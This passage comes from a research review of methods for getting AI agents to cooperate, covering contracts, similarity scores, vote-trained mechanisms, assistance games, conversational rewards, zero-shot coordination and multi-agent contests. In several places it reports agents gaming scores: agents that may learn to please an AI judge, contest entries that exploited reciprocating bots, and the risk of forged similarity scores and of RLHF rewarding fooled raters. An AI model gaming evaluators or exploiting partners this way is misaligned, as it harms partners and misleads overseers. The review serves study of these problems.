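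Across six models, Wyse and colleagues found that agents did poorly on these unequal boards, and that contracts could produce better results than ordinary trading. Since the same model played both sides and a separate model acted as judge, the results don't show how contracts would work between agents from rival developers, or against an agent that tries to mislead the judge. An operator also has to decide which agreements to enforce, because a binding contract can support price-fixing just as well as useful cooperation.

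### Cooperating because the partner is similar

A platform might get agents to cooperate without enforcing anything by telling them how alike they are. Suppose an agent believes that, if it changes its plan, its partner will make the same change with probability $b$. If both plan to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent expects $b \cdot 1 + (1-b) \cdot 3 = 3 - 2b$ points from defecting. When $b$ is above one half, this is less than the 2 points it would get from cooperating. The argument is controversial because the agent's choice may be evidence of what its partner will do without influencing it.

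*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, when it did so 70% of the time, and returned to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

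Cooperation hardly depended on where the score came from. The researchers told five of the models that the score was based on moral dilemmas, personality tests, exam questions or, as a control, random die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated the random scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

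Models also overestimated how similar they were. On a very hard exam, their answers differed so much that similarity scores based on actual agreement led to almost universal defection. When each model instead judged its similarity to another from that model's answers and explanations, the similarity scores were much higher, and average payoffs rose to 62% of the way from the mutual defection payoff to the mutual cooperation payoff.

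The best versions recovered between 72% and 80% of the possible gain, depending on how the researchers calculated similarity. Kundu and colleagues rank this alongside mediation and contracts, but they compare similarity's results in the prisoner's dilemma with the other methods' averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracts 0.84, so similarity looks less competitive. Similarity also worked poorly in a public goods game with more than two players.

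A similarity score is also easy to abuse if agents don't check what it is based on. An agent that can forge a high score, or persuade the platform to report one, can get a trusting partner to cooperate and then defect against it. Contracts don't have this weakness, because a defector has to pay regardless of what its partner believed about it.

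## Combining preference learning with multi-agent methods

An operator that sets the rules for a group of agents also decides how they share the gains from cooperation, and it may not know which division people would accept. It can find out by letting people try different rules and vote on them. Methods that combine preference learning with multi-agent methods all start from human judgements like these, or from a model's imitation of them. They differ in whether they use the judgements to design the rules, to help an assistant estimate its user's goal, or to reward each message in a conversation.

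### Learning a rule from votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find a redistribution rule that would win an election. Groups of four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players chose how many coins to put in a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60% and was then divided among the players according to the rule.

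The researchers compared their learned rule with three standard ones. A strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. A libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they contributed. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a poor player who gives everything gets as much as a rich one who does. The table shows what players end a round with if the rich player starts with 10 coins and the poor players each start with 2 and contribute everything.

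| Rule | Rich player contributes all: rich / each poor | Rich player contributes nothing: rich / each poor |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 / 6.4 | 12.4 / 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 / 3.2 | 10 / 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 / 6.4 | 10 / 3.2 |

The libertarian rule removes the social dilemma but preserves the inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives poor players a good reason to contribute, but the rich player does better by keeping its coins. Real players largely followed these incentives. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute while the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

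Koster and colleagues searched for a better rule in four steps:

1. They trained neural networks to imitate people's play, using about 4,000 players' records from pilot games.
2. They added a formula that predicted how each simulated player would vote.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the redistribution rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against a rival rule.
4. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

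The voting formula has the same shape as the one for fitting a reward model to comparisons:

$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4(p_A-p_B)}}.$$

Here $p_A$ is the player's total payout under rule A, measured in multiples of its starting coins. A lead of 1 gives rule A about an 80% chance of the vote. To get that lead, rule A must give 2 extra coins to a player who starts with 2, but 10 to a player who starts with 10, so it can win poor players' votes with fewer coins. However, a rule that takes too much from the rich player leaves less in the fund for everyone.

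The real votes had consequences, because a rule's share of the group's votes set the probability that the group would play a paid bonus round under it. The learned rule won a majority against every rival:

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players that maximise their own payoff | 57.2% |
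| Human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when starting coins were most unequal, winning 47.4% of the votes. The human referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They responded less to contributions than the learned rule did, and rewarded poor players too little for contributing generously.

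The comparison with the rule trained on self-interested players matters most for a designer who wants to use this method with AI agents. When starting coins were unequal, that rule paid mainly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well. A learned rule can therefore fail if the simulated players don't behave like the real ones. All the real players were people, so an operator would have to fit new simulations to its AI agents, and probably refit them whenever developers updated the models. The operator would also have to decide whether the agents or their users should vote.

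Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest adding minority protections to the training objective, but did not test any.

### Sustaining a common resource

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later trained a rule to maximise players' total earnings instead of their votes. A manager offers four players coins from a common pool that holds up to 200. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. If the manager offers all 200 coins and the players return about 143, the pool refills and they can keep the other 57 every round. If they return less, the pool shrinks, and once it is empty the game ends.

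Two simple rules failed for different reasons. Offering every player an equal share encouraged free-riding, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. Offering coins in proportion to what each player last returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players, because a player that returned nothing got no further offers and could not rejoin.

The trained manager usually excluded a defector for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring it back. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. Its games lasted to the end 65% of the time, and all four players were still active in 55% of those games. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal.

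The researchers then wrote a simple rule to imitate the manager. The rule divides a fraction $(R/200)^{22}$ of the pool equally, where $R$ is the number of coins in the pool, and the rest in proportion to players' last returns. It shares everything equally when the pool is full, but only about a third equally at 190 coins and a tenth at 180. This rule produced about as much total income as the trained manager, with less inequality.

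Players earned more under a manager retrained on the new data than under the simple rule, but they preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The instructions may explain part of this, because they described how the simple rule worked but gave only the trained manager's general aim. Still, the result suggests that maximising total earnings can miss things people care about, which a vote might reveal.

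*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on auctions and taxes. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, where each participant exchanges resources only with others nearby.

### When only the user knows the goal

An AI assistant often has to act before its user has given any feedback. In an assistance game, which models this situation, a person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The AI learns the goal as part of the game, and the person can choose actions that make it easier to infer.

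Suppose a person wants either a house or a garage, and the assistant considers them equally likely. The person first places a block on the left or the right. Either placement earns 1 point, whichever building the person wants. The assistant then builds a house or a garage, gaining 2 points for the right one and losing 2 for the wrong one.

If the person chooses a side at random, the assistant learns nothing from the choice, and the pair scores 1 point on average. If the person always uses the left for a house and the right for a garage, and the assistant knows this, they score 3. The opposite code would work equally well. But if the person uses one code and the assistant assumes the other, the assistant always builds the wrong thing and they score −1. The person and the assistant therefore face the same coordination problem as the two cars that must pull to the same side, even though they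 share a goal.

The assistant may also be able to ask. Suppose asking a question loses the assistant half a point and always gets a truthful answer. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, building immediately is worth $4p - 2$ points, while asking first is worth 1.5. It should therefore ask whenever $p$ is below 7/8.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF lacks this incentive because it usually rewards a single highly rated reply. RLHF can also reward an assistant for fooling the person who rates it. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the assistant achieved the real goal, so misleading the user doesn't help. To calculate this reward, the developer still needs training tasks with known goals.

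Assistance games are hard to solve exactly because the assistant has to plan for every goal it thinks the person might have and for what it might learn later. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which the person's first action can reveal the goal, which makes an exact solution practical. The person chooses between actions that are equally good for the task but indicate different goals to the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac demonstrated their method only on a simple block-building task.

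### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games on a much larger problem. In the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to avoid placing them. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions gave a clearer signal but helped only slightly, and even the best version built only 7% of the house. The researchers warn that the changed reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

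AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

The simulated person was critical to this method. Real people completed 42% of the house in five minutes. A model trained only to maximise the reward completed at least 96%, and a model trained only to imitate people completed 17%. Combining imitation with planning gave 44%. The researchers built the imitation part from only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

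They then trained a new assistant with the combined model and compared it with two others. One predicted what a person would do next, much as code-completion tools do. The other had further training on recordings of an expert helper.

| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
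| Also imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, often removing similar blocks after a person removed one or two wrong ones.

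These results show that an assistance game can work better than imitation, but don't show whether it also beats preference training. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF comparison because judges would have struggled to rate single actions, more than half of which are usually just movements. They propose extending their method to language models by simulating users with hidden tasks. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a conversational version in which the agent can ask questions. In its tests, the agent's model of the user differs from the simulator that plays the user, which makes the challenge more realistic.

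An assistance game addresses cooperation between a user and an assistant, but not between assistants that serve different users. Those assistants can face a prisoner's dilemma even if each has learned its own user's goal perfectly.

### Social rewards for conversation

In conversations between agents, it is hard to judge how much each message helped. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for role-played negotiation, persuasion and collaboration. Each agent has a private goal, and GPT-4o scores how well the agent achieved it.

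After a conversation ends, GPT-4o also rates each message's contribution between 0 and 1. Multiplying this rating by the final score gives the message's reward, so a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 earns 4. The researchers calculate similar rewards for maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, put all three on a common scale, and average them. They then train a reward model to predict this average from the conversation so far, and use that model to train the agent.

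The table shows goal scores on 14 difficult scenarios, with a partner that had learned by imitating GPT-4o's conversations:

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o's conversations | 6.76 |
| Reinforcement learning, same final score for every message | 5.61 |
| Separate reward for each message, goal only | 7.21 |
| Separate reward for each message, relationship only | 7.24 |
| Separate reward for each message, all three | 7.81 |

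Giving every message the final score worked worse than imitation alone, probably because it rewarded unhelpful messages in successful conversations. The goal score also fell from 7.81 to 6.69 when GPT-4o saw only the messages up to the one it was rating, instead of the whole conversation.

Combining the three rewards raised GPT-4o's goal scores from 7.21 to 7.81, but raised human judges' scores only from 5.80 to 5.89. GPT-4o had also supplied the training labels, so the agent may have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. The improvement held across five evaluator models and five partner models, which makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation. It could still come from scoring preferences that language models share and people don't.

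A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent cooperates. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. The relationship reward may discourage such claims, but it doesn't measure what the partner gained or lost. A designer who wants cooperation would also need to score how well the partner's goal was met and account for anyone outside the conversation whom a deal could harm.

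### Human preferences about a shared team

A person who works alongside an AI can also judge how the team performs. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) studies teams in which the person compares recordings of joint behaviour. The AI has to learn both what the person wants the team to do and how the person will act.

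In simulations of driving and of robots with jointly controlled limbs, the AI learned best when the simulated person always followed one strategy and supplied its own moves throughout training. Performance fell when the person switched between three strategies, and fell much further when the AI instead guessed the person's moves at random. A real person can't supply moves for millions of training steps, so a developer would need a model of the person, such as the one Laidlaw and colleagues built from 18 sessions.

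Bhambri and colleagues also had 20 people play a version of the cooking game Overcooked with a helper. Only 6 took the bowl the helper passed them, and 2 of these completed the task, while all 10 who fetched their own bowl succeeded. Participants took 93 seconds on average when they could adapt to the helper and 46 when they followed a fixed plan, and they found adapting more frustrating. A reward based only on the finished meal would not reflect this burden, but a person comparing two ways of working together could take it into account.

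Researchers can also use preferences to test an agent rather than train it. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played Overcooked with different AI partners. Half preferred CooT, which adapted over successive games.

### Nash learning does not teach cooperation

Some preference-learning methods use game theory only to combine people's judgements. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness of ordinary reward models, which give each response a single score. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer response B to A, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer C to B. This can happen if there are three equal groups and each has a firm view about only one pair. No set of scores can represent this cycle. If one group becomes slightly smaller, a policy trained on the scores may choose the same response every time.

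Nash learning instead trains a preference model to predict, given two responses, what share of people would prefer the first. It then treats two policies as players in a game, each optimised to produce the preferred response. At the Nash equilibrium, the policy chooses A, B and C one-third of the time each, and a small change in the groups changes these proportions only slightly. Developers also penalise drift from the original model, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium.

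The two policies have no reason to cooperate, because their payoffs always add up to 1, so one can gain only if the other loses. The developer deploys only one policy and uses the other as an opponent in training. Nash learning could still help a designer combine conflicting judgements about a team's behaviour. Any cooperation would then come from training all the agents on the combined judgements, rather than from the game between policies.

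### Choosing a method

No experiment appears to compare the two traditions by training the same agents on the same social dilemma. Liu and colleagues came closest by comparing preference training with training on a well-defined reward, but their agents all had the same objective, so none could gain by defecting. Piche and colleagues compared summed rewards with opponent shaping in actual social dilemmas, but they calculated the sums from known payoffs instead of learning them from people. Tewolde and colleagues compared cooperation mechanisms without training any agents.

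A direct test would train one copy of a model on human comparisons of whole games and another by opponent shaping, then pair both with selfish agents. If the learned reward tracked the total payoff, Piche and colleagues' results suggest that the preference-trained agents would earn more with one another but lose more to selfish partners. Without such a test, the choice depends mainly on what the designer controls and can find out:

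| Method | Who controls the agents | Whose preferences or payoffs the designer must know | Data needed | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning for a team | One owner | Those of the people who judge the team | Comparisons of joint recordings, including some with one weak or selfish agent | Credit for each agent; selfish outsiders |
| Valuing others' payoffs | One owner, or developers who all agree | Usually every agent's payoffs | Practice games | Exploitation by selfish agents |
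| Opponent shaping | Each developer controls its own agent | The agent's own, and sometimes its partners' | Games with partners that learn or adapt | The shaper may exploit its partners |
| Contracts and mediators | Separate developers, on a platform with enforcement | None in advance, if agents propose the terms | Reliable records of what agents did | Unequal bargaining; collusion |
| Rules learned from votes | Separate owners, under one rule-setter | Those of the people the rule affects | Many recorded games and votes | Protection of minorities; agents whose behaviour changes |
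| Assistance games | The assistant's developer | The user's, which the assistant infers | Tasks with known goals and recordings of people | Errors in the model of the user; conflicts between users |
| Social rewards for conversation | The developer of one agent | Those of the judge, often a language model | Scored conversations | The partner's welfare; a judge that differs from people |
| Nash learning | The developer of one model | Those of a varied population | Comparisons of pairs of responses | Cooperation between agents |

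## Training and testing with unfamiliar partners

An agent that cooperates well with the partners it trained with may fail with others. A warehouse robot that has learned to share the aisles with copies of itself will eventually meet a person or another company's robot, with no time to practise together. Zero-shot coordination is researchers' term for cooperating with a new partner from the first meeting, which can be difficult even when everyone wants the same outcome.

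### How self-play creates private conventions

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a small game. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid, with one green square above them and one below. The agents lose a point every step, but earn 3 points for each step on which they occupy different green squares. Two conventions work equally well. Red can go up and blue down, or the reverse.

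Suppose two developers each train a pair of agents by self-play. Pair A settles on the first convention and pair B on the second. The agents need three steps to reach their squares and then gain 2 points a step for the other 97, which makes 191. If the developers swap partners and neither agent changes course, both head for the same square:

| Red agent from | Blue agent from | What they do | Score over 100 steps |
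|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | Pair A | Red up, blue down | 191 |
| Pair B | Pair B | Red down, blue up | 191 |
| Pair A | Pair B | Both up | −100 |
| Pair B | Pair A | Both down | −100 |

If each training run is equally likely to produce either convention, the average cross-play score is 45.5. With ten equally good conventions, two runs would match a tenth of the time.

An agent could avoid the problem by watching which way its partner goes and taking the other square. Self-play gives it no reason to learn this, because its training partner always goes the same way. In a game like chess, each player gains by finding moves the other isn't ready for, so self-play keeps producing new situations. In a cooperative game, neither player gains by departing from a convention that works, so the agents stop exploring.

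*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data in the cooking game Overcooked played very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model that imitated people.

### Other-Play: ignoring arbitrary labels

One remedy is to stop agents from relying on details that a stranger could not know. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to choose one of the 1-point levers, since that scores the most with their own partner. But agents from separate training runs choose the same lever only a ninth of the time, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if they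 all chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out.

Other-Play finds this answer by changing the training objective to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $J$ is the pair's expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine 1-point levers. An agent that always pulls lever 3 then faces a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine. The 0.9 lever stays where it is under every relabelling, so choosing it always earns 0.9.

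Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must play cards in the right order using a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Self-play agents gave the hints secret meanings. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play renames the colours at random for each player in every training game, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

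The researchers trained 12 agents with each version of the method, using different random seeds (the starting values for the random parts of training) and network designs:

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task: predict which of your own cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

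The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at them would not have noticed the failure. The extra prediction task helped more than Other-Play alone did, probably because it encouraged agents to take hints literally.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Cross-play scores among agents trained by the same method can therefore greatly overestimate how well those agents will do with people.

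Relabelling removes only the conventions that depend on the labels. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colours are renamed. The designer must also know the game's symmetries in advance.

Other-Play gives developers no way to choose between incompatible policies that get the same score. Suppose the lever game had an eleventh lever that paid 0.45 points immediately and 0.45 a moment later. No relabelling turns it into the 0.9 lever, so two developers could both use Other-Play and still choose different levers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem. But they point out that developers would have to agree on an arbitrary rule, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid such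 agreements.

### Fictitious Co-Play: training with a varied pool

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners, so that it has to adapt. Training a population of agents together often isn't enough, because they tend to converge on the same habits. Hu and colleagues trained a population this way in Hanabi, and the agents did poorly in cross-play, where they were paired with partners they hadn't trained with.

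Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, kept the partners apart instead. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, half-trained (when it reached 50% of its final reward) and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to do well with partners drawn at random from them.

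Since the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to do all the adapting. The table shows how many soups a pair delivered per game of Overcooked when the new agent met partners from outside the pool:

| Versions in the training pool | With a model of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
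| Fully trained only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Including less skilled partners in the training pool was essential. People playing Overcooked often stand still, which expert agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with experts gets little practice working around someone in its way. The size of the pool mattered less. The agent's score when playing with the model of human play rose from 8.4 after training with 4 separately trained agents to 10.6 with 32, and barely changed with 128.

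In a study with 114 people, human-agent pairs delivered significantly more soups when the agent was trained by Fictitious Co-Play than when it was trained by self-play, in a shared population, or with an imitation of recorded human play. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents as partners, though their preference over the agents trained with imitated human play was only just statistically significant.

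The training partners in the pool differ in their conventions and skill, but they all pursue the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so the whole pool learns to make onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the trained agent spoils it. The pool therefore needs partners with different preferences, including preferences that lower the score.

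Later methods vary the training partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for conventions that work badly with one another, and includes a safeguard to stop agents from sabotaging outsiders. In its user study, people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model that generates new partners and can learn from recordings of people.

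In all these games the players share a goal. Training with varied partners can also teach selfish agents to reciprocate in games where players' interests conflict, as it did in Weis and colleagues' experiments.

### Training across many environments

Fictitious Co-Play agents can still fail in a slightly different setting. In the game with two green squares, they learned to adapt to a partner's choice but could not do so once the squares moved. Jha and colleagues therefore varied the environment instead of the partner. Their method, cross-environment cooperation, trains an agent by ordinary self-play but gives it a new layout in every game. A convention such as "red goes up" does not work when the squares might be anywhere, so the agent has to learn something more general.

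On a layout that was new to it, this agent earned 93.1% of the maximum reward with unfamiliar partners, close to the 95.5% that perfect play would earn. Its score fell to 40.4% when the researchers added a second pair of squares to each layout, which raised the number of good conventions from two to four. Fictitious Co-Play scored 25.1% and plain self-play 8.3%, although both had trained on the test layout.

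For Overcooked, the researchers built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ different kitchens. They compared their cross-environment agents with agents trained using Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which makes the training partner act partly at random and learns to predict its moves. On the five standard kitchens, the cross-environment agents had the best cross-play scores, even though they had never seen those kitchens and the others had trained on them. On 100 new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero.

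The results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played in two of the standard kitchens. They scored higher with cross-environment agents than with Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than with E3T agents. Yet they rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to work with. These agents also collided with people least often. Getting out of a person's way may lower the score, particularly if the person is following a poor plan.

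Extra training on one kitchen improved cross-play there but made the agents worse in new kitchens. Agents trained with both varied kitchens and E3T's partly random partners scored 28 in cross-play on the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained with varied kitchens alone. Jha and colleagues suspect that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

### Do language models already share conventions?

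The agents in these experiments were small networks that started with no knowledge of the world, so the Hanabi and Overcooked scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Language models have learned many human conventions from text and may need less help cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested whether agents can divide up goals without talking. When two or more agents chose the same goal, each decided separately how to settle the conflict. Across more than 8,500 conflicts, agents running on five of the seven models agreed in the first round over 90% of the time. The rate was highest for Gemma 4 12B, at 99.0%, and the other two models, both Llama models, reached 70.7% and 60.6%.

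Each of the seven language models made decisions that let the team finish sooner than a fixed rule favouring the lowest-numbered agent did. But teams using either Llama model took longer than a simple greedy program with no language model.

These figures are self-play scores, since the teams all ran the same model. Shared conventions can also disappear during fine-tuning, as when the two copies of GPT-3.5 learned to pull over on opposite sides of the road for ambulances.

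### Melting Pot: unfamiliar partners with conflicting interests

If interests conflict, an unfamiliar partner might exploit the agent, punish it or free-ride on its work. Melting Pot, a collection of video-game-like environments, tests agents with many such partners. The first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) sets out the procedure:

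1. A developer trains a group of agents on a game by any method, with unlimited practice.
2. Evaluators put some of these agents into a game with bots they have never met, called the background population.
3. In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority and the bots are visitors. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority.
4. The score is the average return of the trained agents.

Resident mode tests whether a cooperative group can keep cooperating when a few outsiders join, and visitor mode tests whether an agent can adapt to how the other agents behave. The agents have already learned the game, so a low score suggests that they have difficulty with unfamiliar partners.

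A 2023 contest used four of the games and attracted more than 600 participants, according to *Melting Pot Contest*. Teams could practise on 22 scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 others. In the practice scenarios for a version of the prisoner's dilemma, some bots always cooperated, some always defected, and others cooperated until they had faced one, two or three defections, then retaliated for the rest of the game.

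*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning entry, for which the team Marlshmallows wrote a fixed set of rules for each game and used no learning. In a game about claiming territory, its agents began with a set sequence of turns and beam shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the sequence as a bot, and tried to shoot it and take its land. In Cleanup, where someone has to clean the water before apples will grow, some agents in the contest identified one another by lining up. They started cleaning so that a reciprocating bot would join in, then left it to work while they ate the apples.

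The scoring rule encouraged this because it counted only the trained agents' returns. In the prisoner's dilemma table, for example, a visitor that defects against a bot that always cooperates raises its own score from 2 to 3, while collective welfare falls from 4 to 3.

*Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of the entries, found that the top ones did better in scenarios that didn't demand cooperation. A high rank in this contest is therefore weak evidence that an agent is cooperative. The contest's appendix compares the trained agents' returns with those of the bots and recommends looking at more than the average return.

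### The Concordia contest for language models

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for language-model agents, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and another language model, the game master, decided what happened. The five settings were haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, negotiating a defence pact between villages, and a reality show built from games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

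Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so richer teams could not win by using a stronger one. The 25 teams that submitted final agents could change only the surrounding code, such as prompts, memory and calculations. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding ways for everyone to gain, which partly avoids Melting Pot's scoring problem. They then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

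The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Expected scores were 0.1 to 0.2 lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the "rational agent", and most did about the same or worse.

The organisers ranked agents by Elo, a rating that rises when an agent outscores others. The five best submissions and the baseline then played a final round with one another:

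| Agent's main idea | First-round rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a personality to counter each opponent | 1588 | 1433 |
| Infer the rules and the other agents' aims, then reason about them | 1577 | 1538 |
| Consider the others' states of mind, and avoid risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| Look for common ground while keeping track of its own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
| Choose the action with the smallest expected loss | 1562 | 1533 |
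| Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

The first-round leader finished last, below the baseline, and the agent that had placed fourth in that round won. Only 26 points separated the five submissions in the first round, so that round's order may have been largely chance. The final order also depends on the ranking method. Three alternative methods gave the same winner but ranked the first-round leader fourth and the baseline last.

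Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that the teams had tuned the agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

### What newer models change

The average of 0.43 came from a small 2024 model aided by clever code, so it is little evidence of how current models would perform. The 2023 Melting Pot scores are also out of date. But more capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found almost no correlation (0.16) between general capability and cooperation across eight models. Groups of o3-mini agents achieved 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 achieved only 17%.

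Newer results also depend heavily on the partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested groups that mixed two models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which players contribute to a shared target and may all lose what they kept if the group misses it. It reports a group outcome of 100% when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played with Grok 4.20, but 9% when Gemini played with Qwen3-235B. The outcome also varied with the number of seats each model held. In groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, it was 23% when Claude held one seat and 100% when Claude held five.

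The same model can look excellent or hopeless depending on which kind of partner it is tested with. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. That is encouraging, but a developer can't predict from an average tendency how an agent will do with a particular partner.

Computing time has been the main obstacle to thorough testing of agents trained from scratch. *SocialJax* (2025) provides a standard way to evaluate agents and nine social-dilemma environments that run on graphics chips, much faster than older versions that relied on ordinary processors. Faster simulation makes it more practical to repeat training and to test many combinations of partners.

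### A test protocol

A developer can combine the strengths of these tests, and avoid some of their weaknesses, with five steps:

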